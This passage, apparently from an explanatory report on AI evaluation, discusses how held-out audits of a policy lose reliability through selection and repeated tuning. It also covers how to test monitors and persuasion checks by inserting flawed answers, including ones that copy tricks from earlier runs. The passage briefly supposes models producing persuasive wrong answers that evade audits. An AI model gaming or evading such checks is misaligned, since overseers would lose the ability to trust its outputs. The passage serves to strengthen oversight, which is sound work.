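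Developers can also make a held-out check less reliable without noticing. Suppose a developer trains ten equally good versions of a policy and releases the one that does best on the 500 planted questions. Luck alone will put the winner's score about 3 points above its true accuracy. Choosing once does little damage, but a developer who adjusts the training after every failed audit is slowly optimising against the audit. Setting aside a fresh set of questions for the final decision avoids this, and a widening gap between scores on the old and fresh sets shows how much less reliable the old set has become.

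The audit also needs testing, because its results can look reassuring after it has stopped working. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company evaluates, during training and again before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The equivalent test for a persuasion check is to insert wrong answers with known flaws, including some that copy tricks found in earlier runs, and count how many the held-out check still catches.
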